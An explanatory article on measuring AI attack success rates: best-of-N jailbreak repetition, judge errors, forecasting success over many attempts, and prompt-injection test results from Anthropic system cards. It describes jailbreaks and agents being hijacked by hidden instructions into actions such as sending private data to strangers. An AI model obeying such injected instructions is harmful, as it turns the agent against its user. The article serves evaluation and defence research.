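# Why an AI system's failure rate under attack depends on the attacker as well as the model

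## Accidental failures and failures someone looks for

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce wrong or harmful text. Developers and outside testers measure how often this happens in two ways. They can sample ordinary requests and count the failures, or they can try to make the model fail and report how often they succeed. Both methods produce a percentage, so they are easy to confuse.

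Insurers also deal with both accidental and deliberate losses. A house may burn because of bad wiring or because someone sets fire to it, and the insurer has to price the loss before it happens. Insurers have covered fire, burglary, car theft, terrorism and computer crime, and each time they have had to decide how to handle people who cause the loss on purpose. That experience is relevant to AI because a safety certificate, like an insurance policy, concerns failures that have not happened yet.

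### Counting failures in ordinary use

Software engineers worked out how to measure ordinary failures long before chatbots existed. Any substantial program accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, proposed treating inputs as random draws and estimating failures statistically. They start with an operational profile, which describes the inputs a program will meet in use and how often each will occur. Testers choose cases in proportion to those frequencies, then estimate the failure frequency, which is the share of inputs, drawn at random from a stated distribution, that make the system fail.

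Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes the quantity as a sum. Take every possible request x, multiply the probability P(x) that a user makes it by F(x), which is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it does not, and add up the results:

failure frequency = Σ P(x) · F(x)

Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, so testers estimate it by sampling requests. If they draw 1,000 requests from the profile and find 10 failures, the estimate is 1%, with a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. According to Zhao, such an interval is valid only if the requests are independent draws from the same profile, the system stays the same, and whoever decides what counts as a failure decides correctly. Real test data often breaks the independence condition because several requests may come from one user or one conversation, and 2,000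 responses can then carry much less information than 2,000 separate trials would.

Because P(x) describes the users, the same program can fail at different rates for different people. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions came equally from both tests would get right answers about 73% of the time, and a user who drew nine in ten questions from the easier test would get them about 87% of the time.

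Rare faults add little to the rate of accidental failures. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each surfaced, on average, about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that surfaces every five years lowers it by 0.2. An engineer who cares about ordinary users should fix the five-year fault and can reasonably leave the hundred alone.

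### Looking for failures

That advice holds only if nobody is looking for failures. To someone who wants the program to fail, a 5,000-year fault is as useful as any other, provided they can find the input that triggers it. Deliberately looking for such inputs, rather than sampling at random, is called adversarial search. Musa and Ackerman treated finding failing inputs as separate from measuring reliability. Zhao compares the first to driving practice and the second to the driving test, but allows one way to combine them. Testers may over-sample the cases they suspect, if they know by how much and correct for it afterwards. This correction is seldom possible for an attacker's inputs.

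Two kinds of attack on language models recur in the literature. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the agent against its user. An agent is a model that can take actions with tools, for example by browsing or sending messages. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the two by who is attacking. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in what NIST calls indirect prompt injection.

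To say how well a system resists attack, a tester has to specify the attacker. A threat model does this by stating what the attacker wants, knows, can reach and can spend. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since a critic can always imagine a stronger attacker. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of an attacker's goals reached under a stated method, number of attempts and rule for judging success. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, these rates are not directly comparable across different threat models.

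Whether the attacker can adapt causes more trouble than any other part of the threat model. A fixed attack set is a list of attacks that testers write in advance and replay unchanged against each system, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to how the system or its defences behave. Fixed sets are quick to run and repeatable, and they show whether a new version has brought back an old vulnerability. But a developer can tune a system until it passes the list, and the score then shows only how the system handles those attacks. Under the scheme in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict how an environment will change, a study that tries one fixed attack on one fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness against someone who knows the defence or can keep trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published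 defences with adaptive attacks and reached success rates above 90% against most of them, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero.

### What repetition does to a small percentage

Even an attacker with no skill at all has one resource, which is to try again. Say that each attempt at some goal succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, N of them all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. So the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, or success within N attempts, is

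1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1%, an attacker has a little under a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, an even chance in 69, and about a 63% chance in 100.

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 9.5% |

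Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a paper that had reported an 89% success rate for its own attack method and 31% for a rival. For each forbidden request, the paper's own method was given eight responses at each of 49 model settings, 392 in all, while the rival was given one. The request in effect counted as a success if any response succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a request with a 1% chance of success per response would count as a success 98% of the time with 392 responses. The published figures therefore don't show which method was better.

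The table also shows that if a developer cuts the chance of success per attempt tenfold, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same overall chance of success. Whether that stops him depends on how much time or money each attempt takes. If a script sends the requests and the provider does not limit them, the extra attempts may take only minutes.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, independent of the rest, and both parts of that assumption are doubtful for a live attack. Some requests may almost never succeed however often they are repeated, while others succeed at once. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so later attempts should do better than earlier ones. If the provider notices the attacker and closes the account, the chance of success drops to zero. The formula therefore best describes a patient attacker who learns nothing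 and whom nobody stops.

Testers use the same arithmetic to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were 1%, then 299 random draws would include at least one failure 95% of the time, so a tester who sees none can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. That is a respectable result for ordinary use, but an attacker who spends an afternoon trying could still succeed almost every time.

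### Three claims about failure

People who discuss these tests often run together claims that need different evidence.

The simplest claim is that some input exists on which the system fails. For a fixed system, whether this is true depends only on the system, not on who is asking or how often anyone would type the input. One example proves it, but passing tests cannot disprove it because the untested inputs always outnumber the tested ones. Much red teaming (having people or programs try to make a system misbehave) aims only to find such an example, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of existence proof. Language models usually choose their words partly by chance, so the same request may fail once and pass the next time. For them, the claim has to be that some input fails with a probability large enough to matter. Knowing that a failing input exists reveals little about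 the danger to ordinary users, as Adams's 5,000-year faults illustrate.

The system's failure rate in normal use depends on the system and on how people use it (its operational profile), and can be estimated from a random sample of that use.

An attacker's measured success rate depends on the system, the attacker, the budget and the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both truly fail under half of all attacks, and an automated judge is right 80% of the time about each. The judge overcounts successful attacks on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates come out at 60% and 46% on average. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, more resources or better luck could achieve. To the extent that the judge is right, a test team's result shows the minimum attackers can achieve, not the maximum.

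The system under attack can include more than the model. One company can surround a model with filters, usage limits and account checks, while another offers the same model without them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer nobody can use for bad things. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, another writer agreed with a number of their points but held that it sometimes makes sense to put the safeguard in the model itself. Both positions are consistent with an attacker's success rate depending on the model and on several things outside it.

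An attacker's success rate differs from a failure frequency because the inputs come from a different source. Ordinary users ask about things like their tax returns and their children's homework, and the location of a model's faults has almost no influence on what they ask. An attacker looks for the faults and changes his inputs to cause failures, so his inputs depend on where the faults are. The distinction is imperfect, because ordinary users also rephrase requests that a model refuses.

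Suppose a model has two faults, each triggered by one ordinary request in a thousand. Fixing one fault lowers the failure rate on ordinary requests from 0.2% to 0.1%. An attacker who relied on that fault will look for the other, and if he finds it, his success rate returns to what it was. The search may take a lot of work, which the success rate alone does not show. Some testers report how many hours it takes to break a model.

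Some of the people who write to a public chatbot are trying to break it, so an analyst could include them in the operational profile and estimate one overall failure rate. That rate would be correct for last month's traffic but might not hold for next month's. The method assumes that the profile stays the same while the system is in use, but the attackers' share of it changes when the developer patches something, when somebody publishes a trick that works, or when the system gains access to something worth stealing. How much it changes is an empirical question, which insurers have had to face with money at stake.

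### How an insurer prices a loss

To set a premium, an insurer first multiplies the frequency of losses by their average severity. If one house in 500 in a district has a fire each year and the average fire costs $100,000, the expected loss per house is 1/500 × $100,000, or $200 a year. The insurer adds its expenses, a margin for bad years and some profit to get the premium.

The calculation works because there are many houses and their fires are mostly unrelated. With 10,000 houses, the insurer expects 20 fires a year, and chance typically moves the count by four or five in either direction, more than a fifth of the total. With a million houses, it expects 2,000 fires and the typical swing is about 45, or 2%. The insurer does not need to know which houses will burn. Past years are also a good guide to the next, because buying a policy does not make a house's wiring worse.

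When a person chooses the time and target of a theft or an arson, the frequency of losses depends on decisions that respond to the price of the goods in the warehouse, the strength of the lock and, when the owner sets the fire, the insurance (insurers call this moral hazard). The average severity is no longer a good guide, because the person can wait until the warehouse is full. Losses are also less independent, because a technique that opens one lock opens every lock of that make, and a good year's record may only mean that nobody had yet worked out the technique. These problems apply strongly to AI, since all customers of a given model use copies of the same system, and a jailbreak that one person posts online is available to everybody within hours.

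Insurers can still cover deliberate losses. They sell burglary cover at ordinary prices, even though burglars choose their houses. When a great many small offenders act separately, their total losses may be nearly as predictable as those from faulty wiring. But past averages may stop being a good guide if a few capable people pick a few valuable targets, or if one method suddenly works everywhere.

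A developer, auditor or government that certifies an AI system has to make some assumption about what causes the failures the certificate covers. If the failures happen by accident, a large random sample can support the certificate, and the certifier's main task is to make the sample match how the system will be used. If someone is trying to cause the failures, the certifier also needs to know who might want them, how much money and effort it would take to cause them, and whether the certificate itself changes what those people do.

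## Repeated attempts on chat models

The easiest way to keep attacking a chat model is to send the same request again. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues found that success rates climb steeply as an attacker tries more copies of a request, each slightly altered. Researchers have since asked what a published success rate means if it depends on the number of attempts, and whether a tester can forecast the rate at 1,000 attempts from fewer.

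### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare an attack success rate to the result of a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these figures to estimate survival among all similar patients, and they would reject the comparison if one figure gave survival after two years and the other after three. A success rate measured on 100 forbidden requests also estimates a wider quantity. Two rates can show that one model is safer, or one attack stronger, only if they estimate the same quantity.

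A chat model's failure rate under attack depends on the attacker's goals, the conditions of the attack, the judge and the aggregation rule. The goals are the forbidden requests and the wider population of requests they represent. The conditions are what the attacker knows and can do. The judge, which may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, determines which replies count as successes. The aggregation rule combines the results of many attempts at a request into one verdict.

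The rule for combining results from several attack methods can alone change the measured failure rate greatly. Suppose an attacker has ten methods and each works on a different tenth of the requests. A tester who tries one method on each request gets 10%, and a tester who counts a request as broken if any of the ten methods works gets 100%. Researchers don't label these rules consistently. Chouldechova and colleagues found "top-1" used both for success by any method on a given request and for the score of the single best method over all requests.

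Poorly chosen goals can also make an attack's success rate misleading. Researchers who examined one large study found that its 160 requests, which supposedly broke AI companies' usage policies, included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under "political activities", they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. The study had reported success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a weakness in the models.

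### Asking the same thing fifty times

The comparison of 392 responses with one came from a paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. They kept the request the same and varied the model's settings, chiefly its temperature, which controls how randomly it picks words. They concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that the extra attempts explained most of the gain in attack success, and they tested this on two sizes of Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023.

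In one experiment, researchers collected 49 replies to each of the same 100 harmful requests at each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, which suggests that most settings had little effect by themselves. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose as the settings became more random.

An average success rate of 20% can come from very different sets of requests. If 20 requests out of 100 always succeed and 80 never do, an attacker who tries each one 49 times still breaks only 20. If all 100 succeed a fifth of the time, the attacker will almost certainly break every one. At the more random settings, many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. The two effects roughly cancelled in the average, but a small chance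 on each try can become a large one over 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues then sent each of the 160 requests from the large study, unaltered, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The large study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, also allowing about 50 tries. The best reached 88% on that model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are only roughly comparable. Some of the 160 requests were harmless, which means 83% is not the share of dangerous requests that the model would answer. But the result does suggest that several elaborate methods did no better than resending the same request.

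Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeated the exercise at an ordinary temperature with 50 requests from a commonly used set. Llama 2 complied with none of them when asked once. When they made each request 100 times, a language model acting as judge counted at least one success for 25 of the 50. A keyword judge, which counts any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, found at least one for all 50.

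Llama 2 is an old model, so these percentages don't show how a current one would do. The experiments are useful mainly because they separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the number of attempts.

### Mistakes by the judge

The gap between 25 and 50 comes entirely from the judging. Chouldechova and colleagues write the effect of judge error as a sum:

measured rate = (real successes caught) × (true rate) + (failures wrongly counted) × (1 − true rate)

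If two systems each fail under exactly half of all attacks, a judge's errors can still make one look more vulnerable than the other. The judge could score one system at 60% by catching 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly counting 30% of the failed ones as successes. It could score the other at 46% by catching 76% and wrongly counting 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so a tester who checked only its overall accuracy would not notice the problem. One recommendation is to report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and each attack.

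Wrongly counted failures distort the measured failure rate most when a system rarely fails. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that counts 30% of safe responses as failures would report about 31%, nearly all of it error.

Repeated attempts increase the effect of the judge's mistakes, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100. If the mistakes are independent, a tester who collects 50 replies per request will record a success for about 39% of requests. Real mistakes probably cluster on certain kinds of reply, so the effect should be smaller, but much of a very high success rate after hundreds of attempts may still come from the judge's mistakes.

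Published tests contain judging mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which the choice of judge decided which model looked safer. A rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less common languages. Over 150 combinations of request and model, a keyword judge counted 144 successes (96%) and a language-model judge counted 4 (2.7%). They read the 50 final replies from one of the models and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

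A judge that is a language model may also give different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of the chip company Qualcomm, counted a success only if the judge gave that verdict ten times in a row. Compared with accepting a single verdict, this lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. The drop disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero. With the temperature at its highest and ten verdicts required, one attack's success rate fell from 86% to 32%. Some of their comparisons used only ten requests, so a single changed result moves the rate by ten points. It isn't obvious that the lower figures are better, because requiring ten matching verdicts removes real successes on which the judge's verdicts vary as well as false alarms, and an attacker needs only one usable reply.

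### Whether published rates hold up

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that published success rates are systematically inflated and that readers can't compare them across papers. Their evidence for inflation is indirect, because they ran their own tests on freely downloadable models and did not repeat the published experiments. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 published attacks under settings matched to the original papers. Its success rates averaged 0.26 points above the published ones, with a typical gap of 5.7 points in either direction and a range from 16 below to 20 above. The team did extra repair work only on attacks that scored far below their published rates, which would tend to raise that average.

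Published rates seem to reproduce fairly well when a second team uses the same model, judge and number of attempts, but they often don't hold when one of those changes. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks, one originally allowed up to 25 replies per request and the other only one. The attack with 25 replies led by 32 points under those limits, but trailed by 50 points when both were allowed at most five replies. Nguyen and colleagues had also cut the number of separate searches that attack could run, so it's unclear how much of the swing came from the reply limit alone. They don't claim that the differences they report are statistically significant.

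A single attack usually has many versions. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the success rate for one version is incomplete without the spread of results across the others the researchers tried. A reader who sees only the best version's result can't tell whether an attacker would need that exact version or could use almost any of them.

### Requests that differ in difficulty

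A test result covers only the number of attempts made, even when the tester reports that number along with the judge and the settings. Testing with many more attempts costs money, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SABER, a method for forecasting the results of such tests.

In the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, every request has the same chance of success, p. Feng and colleagues give each request its own chance, θ, and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average chance is α/(α + β). When α is small, many requests have a chance close to zero, and when β is large, few requests succeed easily.

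The forecast follows in a few steps. A request with chance θ holds out against one attempt with probability 1 − θ, and against N independent attempts with probability (1 − θ)^N. Averaging this over all requests gives the share that remain unbroken. The height of the Beta curve at θ is proportional to θ^(α−1) · (1 − θ)^(β−1), so multiplying it by (1 − θ)^N only adds N to β, and the product is another Beta curve apart from its scale. The average is therefore a ratio of two scaling constants. Using the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, the ratio is

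share unbroken after N attempts = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)]

When N is large, adding α to the number inside a gamma function multiplies its value by about N^α. The second bracket is therefore close to N^(−α), and subtracting from 1 gives

success within N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

The formula makes intuitive sense because, after N attempts, the requests that still haven't succeeded are mostly those with less than about a 1 in N chance of success per attempt, and α determines how many such requests there are.

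As an example, take α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues used in simulations. The average chance of success per attempt is 0.4/4.4, or 9%. The first bracket is about 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158, so after 100 attempts roughly 73% of requests have succeeded and 27% have not. The table compares this with a case where every request has the same 9% chance. The figures for 1 and 10 attempts come from the exact expression because the approximation is accurate only for larger N.

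| Attempts per request | Requests differ (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Every request has a 9% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 73% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

A tester who measured a 9% success rate on single attempts and assumed all requests were equally difficult would expect an attacker to break 90% of them within 25 attempts at each. If the requests differ as in the simulation, the attacker would need about 1,170, because the easy requests are broken early and the hard ones remain. Each further halving of the unbroken share then takes nearly six times as many total attempts, whereas with equal difficulty it takes about seven more attempts.

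A larger α therefore means that success rises faster with repetition. In one passage, Feng and colleagues describe a small α as a sign of rapid growth, which is inconsistent with their formula.

### Forecasting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the forecasts, they collected 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They then drew 100 attempts per request, estimated α, and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts.

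A simpler alternative is to put each request's observed success rate over the 100 attempts into the equal-chance formula, but this is inaccurate for hard requests. A request with a 1 in 500 chance of success per attempt has about an 82% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts. The simple method then predicts that it will never succeed, although it has about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. The simple method missed the true rate by an average of 12.04 percentage points. SABER missed it by an average of 1.66 points, the figure in the abstract and the average of the 12 rows in the results table. The introduction incorrectly gives 1.25.

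The largest error was about 6 percentage points, a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The errors are small, but most make the model look safer than it is, which matters to anyone who wants to use the method for certification.

They also forecast how many attempts an attacker needs to succeed on 95% of the requests. In three cases the forecasts were 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer could report this number instead of a percentage, and customers might find it easier to interpret. However, it does not include the computing time spent preparing the attack.

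The next table gives the fitted values for one of the two judges. ADV-LLM and Jailbreak-R1 are language models that write attacks, and the "random text changes" method alters the letters of a request at random. The average chance per attempt comes from the fitted α and β, and the last column shows the measured rate.

| Attack | Model | α | β | Average chance per attempt | Success within 1,000 attempts |
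|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.44 | 0.67 | 68% | 100% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 93% |
| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 98% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | over 99.9% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 5.55 | 10% | 99% |

On GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM beats random text changes on a single attempt. By 15 attempts, random text changes are ahead, and at 1,000 attempts they lead by 17 points. ADV-LLM succeeds on some requests almost at once and makes little progress on the rest, while random text changes have a modest chance of succeeding on most requests.

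The ranking of the two models can also reverse with repeated attempts. When the attacker makes random text changes, a single attempt succeeds on average 5% of the time against Llama and 15% against GPT-4.1-mini. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has succeeded on 98% of requests against Llama and 93% against GPT-4.1-mini. A buyer who compared only single-attempt rates would choose the model that is slightly worse against a persistent attacker.

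### How far the forecast reaches

Feng and colleagues warn that each fitted value applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and request set. In the table, α ranges from 0.16 to 1.44 even with the judge and requests held fixed. The Beta curve is also an assumption, and it passed their statistical checks in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, unusually many requests succeeded almost never or almost always. The researchers left out the most expensive models of the time, such as GPT-5.2, because of the cost.

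The plain formula implies that every request eventually succeeds, because N^(−α) shrinks towards zero, but a filter might block certain requests every time. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the model in which a fixed share of requests can never succeed. If that share is a fifth, the success rate levels off at 80% however many attempts the attacker makes. A sample of 100 attempts can hardly distinguish the two versions, because a request with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would also fail all 100 times in 99% of samples. Feng and colleagues checked the forecasts against real data up to 1,000 attempts, and a forecast for a million would depend mostly on which version the tester assumed.

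Like the equal-chance formula, the forecast does not cover an adaptive attacker. Even an attacker who never adapts can choose a different method from the one tested. A tester who had measured only ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini would have forecast a 74% success rate at 1,000 attempts, less than one percentage point below the true rate for that attack. An attacker using Jailbreak-R1 on the same model with the same number of attempts would have succeeded on nearly every request.

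## Prompt-injection tests in Anthropic's system cards

The choice of attack and the number of attempts can change the measured success rate of attacks on a chat model severalfold. For an agent that runs code, browses the web or operates a computer, the rate also depends on which of these it is doing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes unusually detailed figures on this for prompt injection. They appear in the system card it issues with each major model, a long document describing how it tested the model's abilities and safety.

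In each scenario of a prompt-injection test, the agent has an ordinary task from its user, and the material it reads contains an instruction from an attacker. An attempt succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction, for example by sending private data to a stranger.

### One model, several success rates

The table gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In every test shown, the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before it acts. The attacker in the coding and graphical-interface tests was Shade, an automated tool from the security firm Gray Swan that revises its attacks as it learns. The browser test used an attacker that Anthropic built.

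| What the model was doing | Extra safeguards | Success per attempt | Scenarios with at least one success | Attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | No | 0% | 0% | 200 |
| Operating a graphical interface | No | 17.8% | 78.6% | 200 |
| Operating a graphical interface | Yes | 9.7% | 57.1% | 200 |
| Browsing the web | No | 0.29% | 2.06% | 10 |

Anthropic's tests produced failure rates of both 0% and 78.6%, so the company and a critic could truthfully quote very different figures. The gap comes partly from the setting, but the attackers also differed. Gray Swan had just supplied a stronger version of Shade for the graphical interface. Against the older version, Opus 4.6 with thinking had scored 0% there too.

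The graphical-interface percentages also come from a very small test. Anthropic later said it had 14 scenarios, so 78.6% is 11 of them and 57.1% is 8. Anthropic adds that the scenarios were simplified, the agent could always encounter the attack, and real success rates would probably be lower.

Extended thinking does not have a consistent effect on attack success. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark of 19 scenarios, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.6 within 100 attempts 21.7% of the time with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic's other tests of that model did not show this pattern. The company was still investigating the result when it published the card, but its checks were limited because it had no access to the benchmark's scenarios. With Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, thinking lowered attack success in coding but raised it in the browser.

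The effect of safeguards varies just as much. The extra safeguards in the table are mainly classifiers, small programs that look for signs of prompt injection and warn the model. On the graphical interface, they roughly halved the success rate of a single attempt, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded in more than half of the scenarios. For Opus 4.8 on the same kind of test, safeguards cut success per attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the share of scenarios with at least one success rose from 50% to 57.1% because one scenario went from no successes in 200 attempts to one. With 14 scenarios, a single successful attempt can move the result by seven points, and a 95% confidence interval around 7 out of 14 runs from about 23% to 77%.

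A classifier that stops more attacks may also interrupt more legitimate work, which attack success rates don't measure. In the browser tests of Opus 4.6 without thinking, attacks succeeded in one of 389 scenarios with the old safeguards and in three with the new ones. Anthropic switched to the new ones because they raised one-fifteenth as many false alarms on real traffic.

### Two figures that need their test attached

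In November 2025, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attacks on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63% within 100. The article attributed these figures to a benchmark by Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 supports this, since Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark is the only test in the card with results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. ART's attacks come from a competition in which thousands of people tried to break AI agents, and Gray Swan kept those that worked on several models.

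The card has two versions of the ART results. One covers only attacks hidden in outside material, and the other also includes attacks by the user, such as jailbreaks. Anthropic notes that success rates rose for every model when Gray Swan added the user attacks. The 63% almost certainly comes from the combined version, because the February card reports a 16.5% attack success rate against Opus 4.5 within 100 attempts for hidden attacks alone. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected some grading errors in between, but the corrections are unlikely to explain such a large drop. Someone who reads 63% as the chance that hostile web pages or emails will eventually take over the agent is probably using a figure nearly four times the benchmark's.

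The other figure, 31.5%, is for Opus 4.8 in the browser without safeguards. Professional testers built 129 browser scenarios with ten attempts in each, and Anthropic reported the results in two ways.

| Opus 4.8 in the browser | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| With thinking, no safeguards | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| With thinking, safeguards on | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Without thinking, no safeguards | 17.8% | 46.5% |
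| Without thinking, safeguards on | 0% | 0% |

The 31.5% and 0.5% figures are both shares of attempts. Counted by scenario, the drop is from 81 of the 129 to five. VentureBeat's headline, *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, uses the per-attempt figure, though the article also explains the per-scenario one.

The share of scenarios is more relevant when an attacker wants to hijack one particular company's agent and can try ten times. The share of attempts is more relevant when an attacker puts an instruction on a public web page and waits, though every agent that reads the page is a new attempt that takes the attacker no extra effort. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.5% of them obeyed it, the attacker would have 50 successes. The real number could be far from 50, because 0.5% is an average over attacks that vary widely in how well they work.

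In May Anthropic gave 7.03% as the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.8 in coding, but in July it described the same figure as the share of all attempts that succeeded. If attackers improve with practice, their first attempts will succeed less than 7.03% of the time.

### Whether persistence always pays

The measured success rates for repeated attacks are well below those given by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N, under which a persistent attacker is nearly certain to succeed unless p is very small. This is what one would expect if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

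| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, combined ART benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | practically 100% | 57.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 rows show results with thinking and without safeguards. Anthropic published the Opus 5 results in July 2026, and those for the graphical interface are the most uneven across scenarios. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, 2,800 in total. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, even though the attacker had tuned the attacks on those scenarios.

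That is evidence against the claim that an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, at least within a few hundred attempts. The result does not hold for every model. Opus 4.8 without thinking failed in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and cheaper model, failed in all 40. Also, 200 failed attacks do not prove that a scenario is safe, since each attempt may still have a small chance of success.

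The attacker's goal also affects how reassuring the 13 scenarios are. An attacker who needs the agent to do one specific thing may be limited to a scenario where attacks never succeed, but one who will accept any harmful result can use the fourteenth scenario.

### Better attackers, same model

Anthropic's cards also contain something close to a controlled experiment, in which the attacker changed and the model stayed the same. In November 2025, Shade made 200 attempts per scenario on Opus 4.5 as it operated a graphical interface with thinking on, and none succeeded, with or without safeguards. Anthropic wrote that the model had reached the best possible score on the test and that it would develop stronger attacks. When it tested Opus 4.5 again in February with a stronger version of Shade, attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. The earlier 0% had therefore mostly measured the attacker's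 limits.

Opus 4.8 had also scored close to zero on Anthropic's automated browser test, so the company hired professionals to look for new attacks in more complex web pages, and their work led to the 62.8% figure. In coding, Shade found no successful attacks on the newest models until Gray Swan trained a stronger version against older models. That version succeeded against Opus 4.7 in 60% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Anthropic did not publish the stronger version's result against Opus 4.6, which had scored 0% in February, and warned readers not to compare the new figures with those in earlier cards.

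Results on fixed attack sets can mislead for the same reason. Anthropic warns of this in all four cards, citing a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated most of the 12 published defences tested.

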